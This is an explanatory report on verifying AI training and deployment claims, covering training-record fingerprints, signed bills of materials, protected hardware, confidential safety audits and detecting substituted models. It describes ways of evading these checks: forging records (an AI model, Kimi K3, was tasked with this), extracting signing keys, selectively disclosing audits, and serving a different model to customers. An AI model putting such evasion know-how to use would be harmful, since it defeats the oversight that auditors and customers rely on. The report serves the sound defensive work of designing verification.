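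They also attacked the fingerprint on a model with 100 million parameters. Starting from an honestly trained model, they tried to change its answers to one set of texts as much as possible while preserving its answers to another set and keeping the fingerprint intact. In one version of the attack, they allowed only changes that *Q* shouldn't register. The fingerprint check still caught every altered model they report, and trying to evade the check made it harder to change the model without damaging its ordinary behaviour.

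In exact arithmetic, changes that *Q* doesn't register would leave no trace, so rounding errors presumably revealed these attempts. An attacker who controlled rounding more carefully might do better. Liu and Sharma claim only that the fingerprint resists "trivial" attacks of this kind. In another test, they randomly changed particular parts of a model, and the changes that escaped detection were too small to alter the model's most likely next words.

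"Training Witnesses" tested the attesting program by giving the software to the AI model Kimi K3 and asking it to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. Kimi K3 failed after eight hours. The paper acknowledges that this was not a professional security audit. A frontier developer would also be a much stronger opponent, with its own engineers and models.

The method adds little overhead compared with zero-knowledge proofs. In the reference run, training a 2.02-billion-parameter model took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. This was a favourable case because the two H100 chips spent much of their time exchanging data, and the prover could copy what it needed during those periods.

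### From two chips to a frontier run

Liu and Sharma find that the overhead grows steadily with model size, but their largest model had only two billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 200 times as many and used about 8,000 times as many chips. They also measured the overhead over only 100 million tokens of training, while OLMo 2 1B, which is smaller than their largest model, was trained on four trillion.

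Even if the method worked equally well at that scale, taking 19% longer could add $19 million to a $100 million run. A full-access AAL-3 audit might cost less, at several million dollars a year. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a frontier developer would accept only a single-digit percentage overhead. Fairly Trained's small music companies seem more realistic first users, though Liu and Sharma tested the method only on language models.

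### Who protects the attesting program?

The attesting program runs on computers that the developer controls, and its secret keys are in their memory. Liu and Sharma use white-box cryptography, which disguises the program's code to make the keys hard to extract. They have to assume that the developer can't extract, change or imitate the code. A developer that obtained the keys could sign a completely invented record, and the calculations about replay would no longer matter.

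The program also shares a Python environment with the developer's code. It checks whether anyone has altered the functions it relies on, but Liu and Sharma describe this protection as best-effort. In theory, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the program had run correctly, with no need to hide keys from the developer, but this would be slower. Another option is to use chips that sign statements about the software they run.

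A certifier could avoid the problem by replaying the sampled updates itself, as in *ReplayAudit*. It would need matching hardware and the developer's weights and training data. A developer that considers its data a trade secret might refuse to share it.

### Secret data and hidden models

The verifier can check less when the developer publishes less.

| What the developer makes public | Can outsiders check the full training data? | Can outsiders check that a particular text is missing? |
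|---|---|---|
| Data, training procedure and weights | Yes | Yes |
| Weights but not training data | No | Yes |
| Only access through an interface | No | No |

With an open-weight model, a customer can verify that the developer didn't train on a well-known test's questions, but can't get a list of what it did train on. Outsiders can't run this check on most of the leading commercial models, which are available only through an interface, because they have no weights to compare with the record. A certifier could examine the weights in confidence, but customers would still have to trust that the developer was serving the same model.

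A search for missing text also finds only exact matches. If the recorded passages are 50 tokens long, a developer can avoid a match by changing one token in every 50, and the model will still learn almost the same things from the altered novel. Translating the novel would have the same effect. Neither method requires false updates, because the developer would truthfully record the altered text.

The record also doesn't show how the starting weights were made, so a developer could train a model on pirated books, use the result as its starting point, and then produce an accurate record of further training on licensed text. Liu and Sharma assume that a verifier would notice this by inspecting the starting weights. For a model trained from scratch, a certifier could require weights generated from a published random seed. For a fine-tuned model, it would also need a record of the original training,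 as Fairly Trained requires outside models to meet its standard.

### Proof of use is not proof of permission

A complete and honest record can describe a model trained entirely on pirated novels. Its digests identify the text, but the record doesn't show who owns the text, whether they agreed to its use, or whether it is harmless. *ReplayAudit* explicitly excludes from its scope harmful data that the developer has openly committed to, because a replay would confirm that the developer used it exactly as declared.

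The method would nevertheless be useful to a certifier such as Fairly Trained, which now has to trust that an applicant's list of datasets is complete. A music company could declare forty licensed catalogues and commit to them before training. Fairly Trained would review the licences, and the training record would show that the company had probably not added a large folder of pirated recordings. The certifier would still need access to the catalogues, or a way to match their digests with the licences.

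Liu and Sharma have set up a public website where developers can submit their records for automatic checking. The site also lists unverified runs, for which readers have to trust the developer. Submitting records is voluntary, and if a developer is caught cheating, the method's only penalty is to reject its record. A certifier that adopted the method could add a further penalty by contract. If that penalty were as heavy as the one in the licensed-data example, even the 1% replay rate could deter a developer from training on a large pirated collection, as long as the attesting program remained secure.

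## Signed records and secure hardware: tying a certificate to one model

A developer can have an honest training record and a genuine certificate for one model while its customers use another. Customers couldn't detect this by checking that the certificate is genuine, so the certifier has to tie the certificate to the model's files instead of its name.

### A certificate for one file

Certifiers usually tie a certificate to one model by including a digest of the model's weights. Suppose a certifier approves version 2 of a music generator, whose weights have a digest beginning with 7f3a. If the developer displays the same certificate beside version 3, anyone with the version 3 file can compute its digest and see that it doesn't match the one in the certificate. With SHA-256, a widely used method, nobody knows how to make a second file with the same digest.

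The certifier can add digests of the training data, code and settings, then sign the whole record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record came from the certifier and that nobody has changed it.

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a prototype that produces such records automatically. They call the record an AI bill of materials, after the lists of components that some software companies keep. The platform works as follows:

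1. The developer uploads a starting model, a dataset and settings, but can't run its own code on the platform.
2. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment and records the software it used.
3. It computes SHA-256 digests of the inputs and outputs, including the dataset and the trained model, and signs a file that links them.
4. It writes the bill of materials in a standard format and signs that too.

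Users can have the platform check the bill of materials together with the linked file, or the linked file alone. They can also upload a model or dataset to see whether its digest matches, or have the platform recheck all the stored files.

Producing a record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. This was expected because the longer runs made more passes over the same data and the files didn't get bigger. Computing a digest of Llama 3.1 405B's weights at one gigabyte per second would take about 14 minutes, still negligible compared with months of training.

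The security evidence is thinner. According to the paper's abstract, the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes, but the threat evaluation is based on the design and includes no detection rates. The prototype also handles only classification and regression on tables and images, using approved workflows. A frontier developer would have to give the platform its data and stop using its own training code, which is hard to imagine.

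The prototype doesn't yet publish its records in a public log, a list that anyone can read and that can't be altered undetected. Without one, a dishonest certifier could sign two conflicting records and show one to a buyer and the other to a regulator. A log would expose the conflict and show when each record first appeared.

### What a signature leaves open

A signature shows who made a statement but not whether it is true. If a developer leaves a folder of pirated recordings out of its list of datasets and signs the list, the signature will pass every check. The signature still has some value, because the developer can't later deny having made the claim.

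A record from AIBoMGen is better evidence than a developer's own signed list, because the platform handles the files itself. A user could verify that nobody had altered the licence field, but would still have to ask the publisher whether the licence existed. Vandendriessche and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that the record could turn data consent and licensing into "verifiable fields". They do acknowledge that the platform wouldn't detect poisoning in a well-formed dataset.

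*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) addresses the more practical problem that buyers often don't check. It proposes an automatic gate that examines every model before a company trains with it or deploys it. Developers would sign claims about a model's data, code, software and settings and attach them to its digest, so that nobody could transfer the claims to another file. The gate would check the signatures, scan the files for malicious code, and then allow the model, block it or quarantine it for a person to examine.

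In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a file format that allows hidden code to run when the model loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. This is a position paper, and its authors report no working gate or measurements. They plan to test it on a known attack on software packages, on malicious files collected from Hugging Face, and on models with planted misbehaviour. They concede that scanning can't reliably find planted misbehaviour.

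Such a gate could keep a forged label from fooling a busy buyer, because the software would check the certificate every time. But its decisions would still depend on the company's policy. If a company set the gate to accept any signed claim, it would let in the developer with the pirated recordings.

### Fine-tuned and compressed models

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and therefore its digest, so the original certificate no longer matches. This is desirable for a licensed-data label, since anyone could fine-tune a certified model on pirated novels. But harmless changes, such as converting the model to another file format, also break the match.

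Low-rank fine-tuning changes a model's answers through an add-on, so the digest of the original file still matches. A certificate therefore has to cover every file that affects the output. The system described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) does this by computing one digest for the base model and its add-on together.

A label for derived models would need a signed record of each change, containing the digests of the old model, the new data, the code and the new model. It would also need a rule for when the old model's label carries over to the new one. A licensed-data label could carry over if the old model was certified and the new data met the same standard. A "safety tested" label shouldn't carry over automatically, because even a small change can affect a model's safeguards. A chain of signed records would let Fairly Trained check that the outside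 models a developer builds on meet its standard. AIBoMGen can't yet link its records into such a chain.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) shows how one link could work. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. In the paper's scheme, a program on protected hardware compresses the model, computes its digest before and after, and publishes a signed statement that the compressed model came from the original.

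The statement proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves the same way as the original. In tests, a compressed version of a small Llama model answered 51.4% of a set of knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. The two tests differed in how much text the model could take in at once, so compression may not explain the whole gap.

### Withdrawing a certificate

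If a certifier withdraws a certificate, the developer still has a copy, and its signature remains mathematically valid. The certifier can publish a list of withdrawn certificates, but this works only if buyers check it. Alternatively, it can issue certificates that last a short time, such as 30 days, and stop renewing them when a developer breaks the rules. A buyer who never checks the list would then be misled for at most 30 days, provided the buyer's software rejects expired certificates.

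When a certifier withdraws a model's certificate, it should also withdraw the certificates of models derived from it. Suppose a certified model is found to have been trained on pirated novels after 100 companies have fine-tuned it. Their licensed-data certificates are now wrong too, although the companies did nothing dishonest. If each certificate includes the digest of the base model, the certifier can find all 100 in its records within seconds, whereas with only product names it has to ask every certificate holder.

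A stolen signing key is worse, because the thief can issue certificates that look genuine. AIBoMGen's prototype signs everything with a single key, so a theft would cast doubt on every record it had made. A dated public log would limit the damage, since records that appeared in it before the theft could still be trusted.

None of this stops anyone from running the model. Withdrawal removes the label, and customers then have to decide whether they care.

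### What protected hardware can attest

AIBoMGen needs a trusted platform to monitor the training. Protected hardware could do some of this monitoring while keeping the developer's data secret. This hardware, called a trusted execution environment, isolates a program from the rest of the computer and from the computer's owner, and can issue a signed statement about what it runs.

When the training program starts, the chip computes a digest of the program. The program then computes digests of the training data it receives and the model it produces. The chip signs all of these digests with a key that the chip's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. An outsider checks the signature against the chip maker's records and compares the program's digest with that of a program whose code is public. If the signature is valid and the two digests match, the outsider knows that this program turned that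 data into that model, without seeing the data or the weights.

The program has to be open to inspection. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that an outsider who matches a secret program's digest learns only that "something with this digest is running". It proposes a second protected program that examines the secret one and signs its findings. The prototype ran a security scanner on Python code and did not test AI models.

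Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss signed statements of this kind for training in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed. A limited open-source version already exists. Their design assumes that a chip will start only with approved system software, that its private key stays secret, and that nobody can tamper with the chip without leaving traces. They doubt that current AI chips meet these conditions. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's protective technologies in 2024 alone, and many hardware flaws cannot be fixed after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

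Secure hardware is more vulnerable to people with physical access to it. Imamura describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted signing keys by tapping a computer's memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with such a key could sign a statement about a training run that never happened. He therefore recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, host the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also treats a protected chip's surroundings as something to check separately, and mentions newer work that links a chip's statement to evidence that the machine is in a secured data centre. Neutral hosts may be scarce, since several of the largest cloud companies develop AI models or own shares in developers.

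Secure hardware now causes only a modest loss of speed. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work with protection on and off on one machine with eight chips. Protection slowed training by 10–13% and well-configured inference (the use of a finished model) by about 1–3%. Poor configurations lost 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, didn't test whether the protection held or measure traffic between machines, which frontier training runs require.

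*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stronger hardware, with each AI chip sealed in a tamper-proof case alongside a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. Any attempt to open the case would erase the signing keys. The second processor could confirm, for instance, that a developer had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact figure. It could also block certain work without a current licence, so withdrawing a model's certificate would become a way to switch the model off.

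Their proposal assumes that the design is open to everyone, that all parties can monitor the supply chain, and that the case can resist attacks by governments. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that very high security could take several years to achieve and that early versions may have to compromise. The design is meant for agreements between rival states. A certifier of music generators could manage with much less, and wouldn't want the power to disable a customer's chips.

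### Training on undeclared machines

Even perfect hardware can record only what happens on the machines that contain it. A developer could train honestly on protected chips and dishonestly on others that it never discloses.

If a label covers only one model, and a trustworthy record follows that model from random starting weights to the finished file, training other models elsewhere doesn't make the label false. The exception is when data produced on those other machines is used to train the certified model. For example, a developer could train a hidden model on pirated novels, have it write a million stories, and train the certified model on them. The protected chips would accurately record that the certified model was trained on those stories. Fairly Trained's rules forbid this, but someone would have to find the hidden model or notice that the stories had no plausible author to catch it.

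A claim about a whole company, such as "we never train on unlicensed data", is much harder to check, because a single hidden training run makes it false. According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier has to confirm both that the declared work was as described and followed the rules, and that no undeclared work took place on known machines or in hidden data centres. They propose six layers of checks, based on published research and interviews with 18 experts.

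| Layer | What it can reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data each chip used | Versions exist, but severe security problems remain |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Could be added to existing chips, but needs more research |
| Power meters and similar sensors | More computing than the declared work needs | Could be added to existing chips, but needs more research |
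| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden runs that employees know about | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres and secret projects | Already in use for other purposes; effectiveness unclear |

The sensors would help check a developer's declared training runs against how much its chips were used. A developer with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours to account for over 90 days. If its declared runs account for only 15 million and the power meters show that the chips were busy throughout, it would have to explain the other 6.6 million. But if the measurements are accurate only to within 5%, 1.08 million chip-hours could go undetected, enough to keep 500 chips busy for the whole period. That might be too little to train a frontier model, but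 it is plenty to train a small one that writes stories.

Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so it wouldn't cover most of Fairly Trained's certificate holders. A private certifier also has no intelligence service, but it could require a whistleblower channel as a condition of the label. This is probably the cheapest way to learn about a hidden training run that several employees must have helped set up.

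### Safety tests inside protected hardware

Developers don't want to give auditors their weights, and auditors don't want to show developers the test questions in advance. Protected hardware can keep both secret. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

In the method Schnabl and colleagues propose, the developer and the auditor first check that a protected program is the one they agreed on. The developer then sends the program the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. The program runs the tests and posts the overall result to a public log, signed together with digests of the model, the code and the questions. A developer can't attach a good result to another model, because the digests won't match.

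The prototype ran a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Amazon's protected servers. It was asked 500 questions from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Protected, ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Unprotected, ordinary processor | 2.04 | $2.61 |
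| Unprotected, AI chip | 202 | $0.12 |

Protection therefore multiplied the cost by about 2.2. The paper also gives a cost of 21.7 times that of an AI chip, but its own table shows that this ratio is for the unprotected processor. The protected version cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip and would have needed 15 hours for 100,000 tokens, compared with about eight minutes on the AI chip. Most of the gap comes from using an ordinary processor, which the Amazon system required. The authors expected a version on protected AI chips to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected testing, and Asad and Grunseid's later measurements suggest that the penalty could now be far smaller.

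The signed result proves a model's score, but whether that score is evidence of safety depends on the tests. Imamura warns that a developer may run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. If a model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a developer that tries 30 slightly different versions has a 79% chance of getting at least one pass. The certifier should therefore fix the tests in advance and ask for the results of every attempt.

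### Is the certified model the one answering?

Comparing digests requires the model file, which most customers of commercial models never receive. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found evidence consistent with false claims about the model at some of their access points. This shows that the risk is real, though it doesn't implicate the official services.

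Customers can try to recognise a model from its answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways of doing this:

- Asking the model its name was unreliable. An instruction to claim to be Llama, hidden from the customer, usually fooled this check, and models rarely knew their own size or whether anyone had compressed them.
- Programs trained to recognise a model's style did no better than a coin toss at telling compressed models from the originals. Earlier research had found that such programs distinguish unrelated models about 98% of the time.
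- A statistical comparison of many answers became weaker when the provider sent only some requests to the substitute.
- Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each word worked better, but some providers don't reveal them.

A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model. Newer methods make cheating harder. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give, and reports that it can detect a low rate of substitution with few queries. The method is also designed to avoid flagging honest providers, whose settings can change a model's style.

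All these methods need genuine answers from the certified model for comparison. If the model's weights are public, testers can generate these answers by running the model themselves. If the weights are private, the developer would have to supply the answers or let the certifier collect them during the audit.

Protected hardware can check the model more directly. In the last step of Schnabl and colleagues' method, the protected program loads the model and stops if its digest differs from the audited one. Otherwise, it signs each answer together with the customer's question, the model's digest and the audit result. The customer never sees the weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* adds the provider's standing instructions to the signed statement, so the provider can't secretly change those either.

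Parts of this are already on the market. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure has a protected service whose public policy specifies the approved model versions, and that Anthropic has published a technical approach to protected inference. A certifier could build on these by adding its certificate to the approved digest, though neither is itself a training label.

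### A genuine certificate and a different model

Suppose a company called Larch trains model A on licensed books and gets a certificate containing A's digest. It then trains model B on pirated novels and finds that B writes better. Larch serves B to customers as "Larch 2" and displays A's certificate on its website.

| Check | What the customer finds | Does it catch Larch? |
|---|---|---|
| The certifier's signature | Valid | No |
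| The list of withdrawn certificates | A's certificate is current | No |
| The digest of the file that Larch shows the certifier | Matches A | No |
| A replay of A's training record | Correct | No |
| Asking the model its name | "Larch 2" | No |
| A statistical comparison with A's answers | Differences | Perhaps |
| A signed answer from protected hardware | B's digest, or no signature | Yes |

The first four checks fail because they all concern A, and everything Larch has said about A is true. The statistical comparison may work if Larch sends every request to B, but if Larch recognises the test questions and sends those to A, the answers will pass.

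Signed answers catch Larch because A's digest has to appear beside the text the customer received. Larch can't let A answer and then have B improve the prose, since any edit breaks the signature. If Larch sends only one request in ten to B, a customer who checks 20 answers at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one from B. Larch can't spot the test in advance, because the customer chooses which answers to check after receiving them. The customer could also easily use software to check every answer.

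Larch could still extract the signing key from a machine in its own building and sign whatever it liked, so the certifier should require a neutral party to host the machine. The certifier should also make signed answers a condition of the label, because most honest companies don't provide them today, and a customer who sees no signature on Larch's answers has no particular reason to be suspicious.
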